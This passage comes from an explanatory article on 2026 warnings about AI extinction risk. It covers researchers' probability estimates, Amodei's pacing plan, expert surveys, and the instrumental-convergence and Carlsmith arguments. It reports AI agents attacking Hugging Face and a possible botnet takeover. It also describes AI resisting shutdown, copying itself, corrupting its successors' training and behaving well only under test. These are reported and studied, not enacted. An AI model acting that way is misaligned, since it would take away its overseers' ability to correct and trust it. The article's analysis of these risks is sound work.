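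Some of those people then confirmed it under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment research, wrote that he and others "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right. Paul Christiano's support was perhaps more informative, because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and was joining OpenAI's non-profit arm to work on reducing that risk.

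Hubinger also said that "the risk from present models is low", so his estimate is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and it assumes that companies keep building more capable ones. The estimate quickly became less precise as people repeated it. The Hindustan Times article gave the period as "this decade" instead of the next ten years, although the decade had little more than four years left in September 2026.

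Others rejected the forecast or the practice of putting numbers on it. Melanie Mitchell told CBS News that current systems were "nowhere near" the general abilities of humans. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in an interview that Gulf News carried. He thought the situation was still controllable but wanted governments to regulate AI.

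### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

Four days after Coxon resigned, the head of his former company, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown him what a badly aligned group of AI systems might do if it were more capable.

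Amodei thought that in 6 to 12 months such a group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He assumed that the agents would become more capable while misbehaving at roughly the same rate. His warning is reasonable if, as he believed, alignment improves more slowly than capability, but it is much weaker if developers correct the faults as they find them. Unlike Wiener, Amodei gave a date, but he claimed only that agents "could be capable" of the attack, so an uneventful year would not prove him wrong.

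His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods and safety promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
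3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He argued that today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two would be useful. Those who signed the 2023 letter could reply that the time to agree on rules was before the race became so intense.

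Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would accept similar evaluators. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a model that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, whether or not customers can use it.

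Unlike a researcher who resigns, the head of a company can change how it behaves. Outsiders can later check whether Anthropic admitted the evaluators. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and earlier in 2026 it had dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate. That may be true, but the episode shows that voluntary promises offer little assurance once keeping them would put a company at a disadvantage.

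### The Security Council and an academic paper

On 23 September Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council, along with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Amodei said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Bengio told the council that "the dangers are real and imminent". Amodei's wording was milder than Hubinger's, which fits Coxon's account of how executives talk in public, but Amodei may also have thought the danger was smaller.

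Delangue, whose company had suffered the July attack, took a different view. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-based narratives" lead to bad decisions. He argued that the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Hugging Face distributes such models, so he too was recommending something that suited his company.

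On 28 September more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether better software alone could bring about Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion. The co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

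The proposed mechanism is a loop in which AI systems act as additional researchers and produce better AI systems, which then do more research. Good ideas also tend to become harder to find, which works against the loop. Chan and colleagues express the balance between the two as *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the work. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. If it equals 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. An earlier study they cite estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, advances would come ten times as fast as they do today within about a year and a half.

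It is a large assumption that nothing else gets in the way, and the paper acknowledges several possible obstacles. Experiments need computing power, and the available data suggest there would be no explosion if that need grows as fast as the largest training runs. Some tasks may be hard to automate. A training run can take three months or more, and the researchers have no direct evidence on how much such delays would matter. They also write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

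They expect human control to weaken because people would take less part in the research. Staff would have fewer chances to notice faults and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also corrupt the training of its successors. At the extreme, people could be marginalised or go extinct. The paper recommends that governments find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one.

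This warning is more useful than a letter or a percentage because a sceptic can dispute the value of *r* or the assumption about computing power. But much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of its research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that only the companies have much of the necessary data, and suggest that governments consider requiring standardised reports.

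### How governments answered

President Trump rejected the warnings within days of Amodei's essay. He called them a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to the Hindustan Times article, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ. But Veiga reports that he also acknowledged a need for some regulation. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

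At the Security Council the next day, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body, while Britain, France and China supported some form of further regulation, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. But China did not support Amodei's plan, which the state newspaper Global Times described as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China. Amodei had given the newspaper grounds for suspicion, since he also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and did not want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States.

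On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its terms resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, though Trump had just called the justification for that plan a hoax.

Some members of Congress wanted much more. On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid developers to create systems that surpass human cognition and can resist being shut down, and would halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. A narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or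 shut down their systems, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. The people warning about AI can all support keeping the ability to switch a system off, but they disagree about the ban. Sanders used the companies' own admissions to argue for it, while Amodei opposes stopping development.

### More warnings from October to December

The warnings continued through the autumn, and the figures rose. On 23 October Turner told a conference in India that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), on the tabloid site RadarOnline. In November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

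Christiano, by then a board member of OpenAI's foundation, spoke that month at conferences in Toronto that Hinton had organised. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that he compared the odds of an AI takeover to a coin toss if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. On 11 November, Hinton described the talks, saying that Christiano "sort of" thought a takeover could happen within 18 months and that this was terrifying. Hinton planned to repeat the message to government leaders that Friday, but his summary left out the condition that nobody intervened, which they would particularly need to hear.

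By this point half a dozen figures were in circulation, and they measured different things.

| Who and when | What would happen | Period | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% | CBS News |
| Max Tegmark, MIT professor, September 2026 | Loss of control, if an unrestrained race produces billions of superintelligent robots | A few decades | "Way above 50%" | CBS News |
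| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Turner, October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | One in three | RadarOnline |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if laboratories race and nobody intervenes | Not given | About 50% | La Nouvelle Tribune |

Only Hubinger and Turner were estimating nearly the same thing, and Turner's figure could be about three times Hubinger's. Christiano's rise from 15% to 50% may not reflect a change of mind, because the second figure assumes that nobody intervenes. Abbass has a point when he calls such numbers unscientific, since there are no past takeovers to calculate them from. They are still clearer than phrases such as "meaningful risk", which might mean 1% or 50%, but they lose much of that clarity when quoted without the outcome, period and condition, as they often are in headlines.

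Also in November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of AI that improved itself without limits. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to warn Congress before it acted.

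After asking companies to cooperate, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. By then, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, so the company had started to keep its September promise. He still thought a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed careful developers could make the risks very small.

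Mowshowitz, who had praised the employees' letter, was less satisfied with this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objected that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it. He thought Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to set a good example. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say in that passage what evidence would persuade him. Etzioni had at least named his canaries in advance.

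## How many experts share the concern

Hubinger, Turner and Christiano volunteered their estimates, so the estimates don't show what the thousands of researchers who kept quiet believe. Surveys reach some of those researchers. The main series comes from the research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (15%) took part. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential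 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the total of the answers divided by their number. The mean is much higher here because a minority gave very high figures. One answer of 90% adds as much to the total as 18 answers of 5%. The median better reflects what a typical respondent thinks, but it does not show how widely the answers varied. Of those who answered this question, 47% gave a figure of at least 10%.

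Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate. They analysed 1,580 of these responses after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

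The median doubled from 5% to 10% in 14 months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 47% had already answered 10% or more in 2023, so only a few more had to do so for the median to jump. When the team pooled all the versions of the extinction question in the new survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. All of them answered long before the incidents and resignations of 2026, so the figures can't reflect those events.

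### How the wording moves the answer

The team randomly gave each 2023 respondent one of three versions of the question. It also asked everyone how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would be, defining this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
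|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The version about control comes closest to an AI takeover, and it produced the highest median. Taken literally, the results are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The gap is also smaller than it looks, since 51% and 47% fall just on either side of the halfway point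 that decides the median.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. Respondents in 2023 gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and Grace and her colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. If researchers' answers vary this much with wording, their views about extinction probably aren't precise either.

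Grace's team included the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to cover any outcome that would amount to the end of humanity, even if people survived. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other outcomes. A headline about "a 5% risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

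### Who answers, and who doesn't

At least 85% of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 did not take part, and those worried about AI might have been more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey. Critics also distrust the survey's origins. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses it alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat, and objects that questions framing AI as such a threat promote that idea.

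Grace has a good answer to part of this. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered about $50 to attract people with no special interest in it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that people who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI cannot have produced the headline figure.

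This doesn't rule out bias among the people who never opened the survey. Grace knows of a few researchers who avoided it because of their opinions, and thinks such people are probably a small share of those who declined. She is defending her own work, but she also reports a bias that would make the survey understate concern. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher risk estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably included too few staff from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where Grace's team looked for names.

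Some estimates come from much more strongly selected groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% when asked a version of the same question beforehand. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the wording also differed slightly, and AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years since Grace's 2023 survey. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they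 are not representative.

Other groups of experts have given lower figures. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise, Karger and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 people who study existential risk in general. The 88 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 0.38%.

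The AI specialists' 3% was about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Both should be lower than answers about disempowerment at any time, because this question covered only extinction this century. In another 2022 survey, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, while the rest disagreed.

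### Do the least informed worry least?

To find out why experts differ so widely, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and received 111 responses, about 10%. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Most of the people he approached had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also contacted PhD students, some of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work.

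Field found that opinions clustered into two outlooks, similar to those of Samuel and Wiener. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

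The outlooks are tendencies, and many respondents mixed them. Of the respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views. Holding both is reasonable, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

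The evidence for this explanation is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated had a correlation of 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who fears AI has more reason to read about AI safety and learn its terms than someone who finds the idea silly. Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, are both very concerned and familiar with the terms because of their work. A sceptic could even reverse Field's argument, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

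Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading about the risk changes people's views. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell, Joy's essay from 2000, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance were the main obstacle to concern, the warnings should have changed some minds. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. The experiment doesn't refute the ignorance explanation either, because only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 for each text, and people learn little from five minutes of reading.

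Grace's data are a better test because her sample was far larger. People who had barely considered smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate as everyone else, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. People can think about a subject without knowing its technical terms, but if ignorance explained most scepticism, the gap between these groups should have been wider.

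### Probabilities and priorities

In a 2025 survey led by University College London (UCL), more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. This need not contradict Grace's results, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and still worry more about something that is already happening. People asked to name a concern also mention what comes to mind first, whereas Grace's team asked about extinction directly. AI Impacts, which runs Grace's rival survey, criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4% and for excluding about a fifth of completed responses.

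Her own respondents ranked their worries in a similar order. In the 2024 round, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer had that much concern about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%) or AI that causes a catastrophe (43%). People may rank a scenario highly because they think it likely or because they think it terrible, and the question did not separate the two.

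Sceptics can find more support in the 2023 answers. Grace and colleagues asked how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. And 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

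Despite concern about AI, respondents disagreed about how fast it should progress. In December 2024, 34% said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34% chose slower progress, and 29% chose the current pace. Many more, 72%, wanted society to give safety research higher priority.

Experts have sounded more worried in some recent studies, but their samples were not comparable. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews help explain why people at the leading companies later wrote open letters about this risk, but 25 selected people cannot represent the field.

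*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a 21.5% estimate for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. This is higher than Grace's 10%, but losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so a severe cyberattack might qualify without threatening anyone's control over AI.

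The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. The majority for slowing or stopping that Sandle reported presumably comes from this poll. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad.

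Even with a perfectly random sample, 103 answers would leave a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way. The poll was online, so its result also depends on who chose to respond, and no formula can measure that uncertainty. Comparing its 40% with the 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024 therefore can't show whether opinion changed, especially as the questions differed.

### The public

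Fear of AI had also spread well beyond the field. Politico and the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon resigned. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. More wanted to pause AI development (48%) than to continue it (31%).

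Few of these people can have examined the arguments, and many had just seen a week of frightening headlines. Their answers are evidence of how widely the warnings had spread, and politicians will respond to them, but they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. Americans were more pessimistic about AI than experts even before that week. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults.

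### What a percentage can mean

Estimates of the chance of human extinction can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. When a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about three in ten of them. This is why Abbass calls the extinction figures unscientific, and AI Impacts largely accepts his complaint. Grace writes that the forecasts are probably unreliable, and that when experts differ so widely, most of them must be fairly inaccurate. Field cites an estimate of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and one of effectively zero from LeCun.

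The usual reply is that a probability can also express how confident a person is that something will happen, rather than a measured frequency. People can still hold such estimates to some standards. For instance, nobody should think extinction through loss of control of AI is more likely than extinction from AI by any route.

Grace gives two reasons for collecting these beliefs anyway. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI was worried, as Etzioni very nearly did in 2016, and the surveys disprove that. Second, governments that regulate a technology, or leave it alone, are already acting on a guess about its dangers, so they may as well hear what informed people guess. The first reason holds even if every estimate is wrong. The second is weaker, because AI researchers are informed about only part of the question.

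Published figures can also create a false impression of agreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts. A chatbot asked for a second opinion on the experts' 10% estimate may therefore repeat the experts' own figure.

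People who write "5%" may not mean something close to one in 20. Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of only one such result. Her point about rounding is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why changing the format had such a large effect. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would help show how firmly they hold their estimates of 5% or 10%.

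## Why a capable AI might seek control, and the objection that it would not

An estimate such as Hubinger's 10% rests on a chain of reasoning, most of it older than the systems he works on. It starts with the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what people want. The second claim is that a machine with almost any goal would do better by staying switched on and gaining resources. AI may also speed up its own improvement, and people may then be unable to correct a system more capable than themselves. The machine need not hate anyone or be conscious. Sceptics have mostly attacked the second claim, because it is the step from a machine that does its job badly to one that resists the people in charge of it.

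### Getting the goal wrong

In the Greek legend, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that his food did too. Müller and Cannon (2021) write in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that Russell uses the king's name for the problem Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw. Russell says engineers run into it so often because, in what he calls the standard model of AI, they choose an objective, put it into the machine and leave the machine to pursue it. If they forget to include something they value, the machine may sacrifice any amount of it for a little more of what they told it to maximise.

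Russell gave social media as a working example in a 2019 Facebook exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Companies had built software to maximise clicks, and a system that learns by trial and error can get more clicks by manipulating users. Russell compared the damage to externalities, the economists' term for harms that appear in nobody's accounts, such as factory smoke. A government can measure and tax smoke, but putting a price on changes in what people want or believe would be much harder.

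Midas at least got what he asked for, whereas training can teach an AI system the wrong goal even when the reward is sensible, as in the coin experiment. This can happen because developers do not directly control a system's objectives, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*.

Neither kind of mistake is very alarming by itself. Navigation software that sends lorries down farm tracks is a nuisance until somebody fixes it. Fear of losing control is justified only if there is also a reason to expect the machine to obstruct the repair.

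### Why many goals might favour the same means

The American computer scientist Omohundro (2008) described a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed those aims. The robot would adopt them because it could not play chess while turned off and would play better with more computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could easily follow this argument, and complained that very smart adults still fought it.

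The robot would also protect its goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes somebody trying to make the robot care about checkers as well. The robot would judge this change by its current goal, foresee that it would lead to less chess, and resist. Omohundro allowed some exceptions, such as a system that had become very poor and might accept payment for adopting a marketer's aims.

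Bostrom turned such examples into two general claims. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might want to cure diseases or to make paperclips. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), gives Bostrom's list of these means as survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For people, money is a means to many different goals. Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to restore a church both have a reason to earn it, even if neither wants it for its own sake.

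If orthogonality is true, a very intelligent machine will not necessarily have good goals. If convergence is also true, even a harmless-sounding goal could bring the machine into conflict with people, because they use resources and can switch it off. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, although Gallow notes that Bostrom hedged most of his claims and marked them as speculative. Bostrom left open whether such a machine would have any experiences, because his argument concerns only what it would do. An AI would also not need to hate people to harm them. In Carlsmith's account, harming people might be useful to an AI simply because they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources.

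### Faster improvement and harder correction

In a 1965 argument that Müller and Cannon quote, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

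"Unquestionably" is too strong, because progress would fade if Chan and colleagues' *r*, the returns to research effort, were below 1. The rest of the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith puts little weight on one. Rapid improvement would leave people less time to notice and respond to failures, but a machine could resist correction without designing a successor.

Those who expect correction to fail often point to chimpanzees, whose fate humans control because of greater intelligence, not greater strength. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build an AI and what they connect it to.

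His own case relies more on the difference between passive and active harm. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A system with a bad goal and a good understanding of its situation could work against the clean-up by copying itself or by paying or persuading people to help it. It might also gain power peacefully, by providing goods and services that people want. And it could behave well long after its release, for as long as open defiance was not worth the risk. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems must be able to tell that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Without that ability, a system could not choose to behave well only while it was being tested.

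### Carlsmith's calculation

Any of these steps could fail. Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely each one was to hold. He considered AI systems, called strategic agents in the table, that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand how power over people would affect those plans. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives their running product.

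| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
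| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith most doubted the two premises he put at 40%. On the first, he thought it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he expected ordinary tests to reveal many faults before release. On the second, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, which is far short of humans losing control.

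Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total, to 2.6%. Only the two 40% premises can double without passing 100%. Doubling one of them gives 10.3%, and doubling both gives 20.6%. Certainty about the last premise would raise the total only to 5.4%. But someone who believed that the first two premises had already come true would reach 9.9% without being any more pessimistic about alignment. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but he didn't say in his note which probabilities he had changed.

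He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he put low and high estimates into the same calculation, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

Multiplying many steps can make a danger look too small. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance give only 35% overall, and twenty give 12%. People rarely feel sure enough to write 99%, so a critic could make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Each estimate must also assume that the earlier premises are true, which is hard to imagine properly. Someone estimating the chance of $1 trillion of damage must picture a world in which safe agents have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones, but may picture today's world instead. The product also covers just one route to disaster. For example,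 somebody might release a dangerous agent by accident, even without a strong incentive to build it. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that did not fit all six premises.

The opposite mistake is to use too few steps, because people who estimate the chance of an AI takeover in one go can easily overlook how many separate things must go wrong first. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak confirmation because he had grown used to his original figures. He also suspected that such specific pictures of the future generally turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the friends and colleagues he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

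The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling who is right. LeCun, for example, thinks AI makers can easily avoid the dangerous behaviour, so he would presumably give the third premise a probability close to zero, which would lower Carlsmith's total.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

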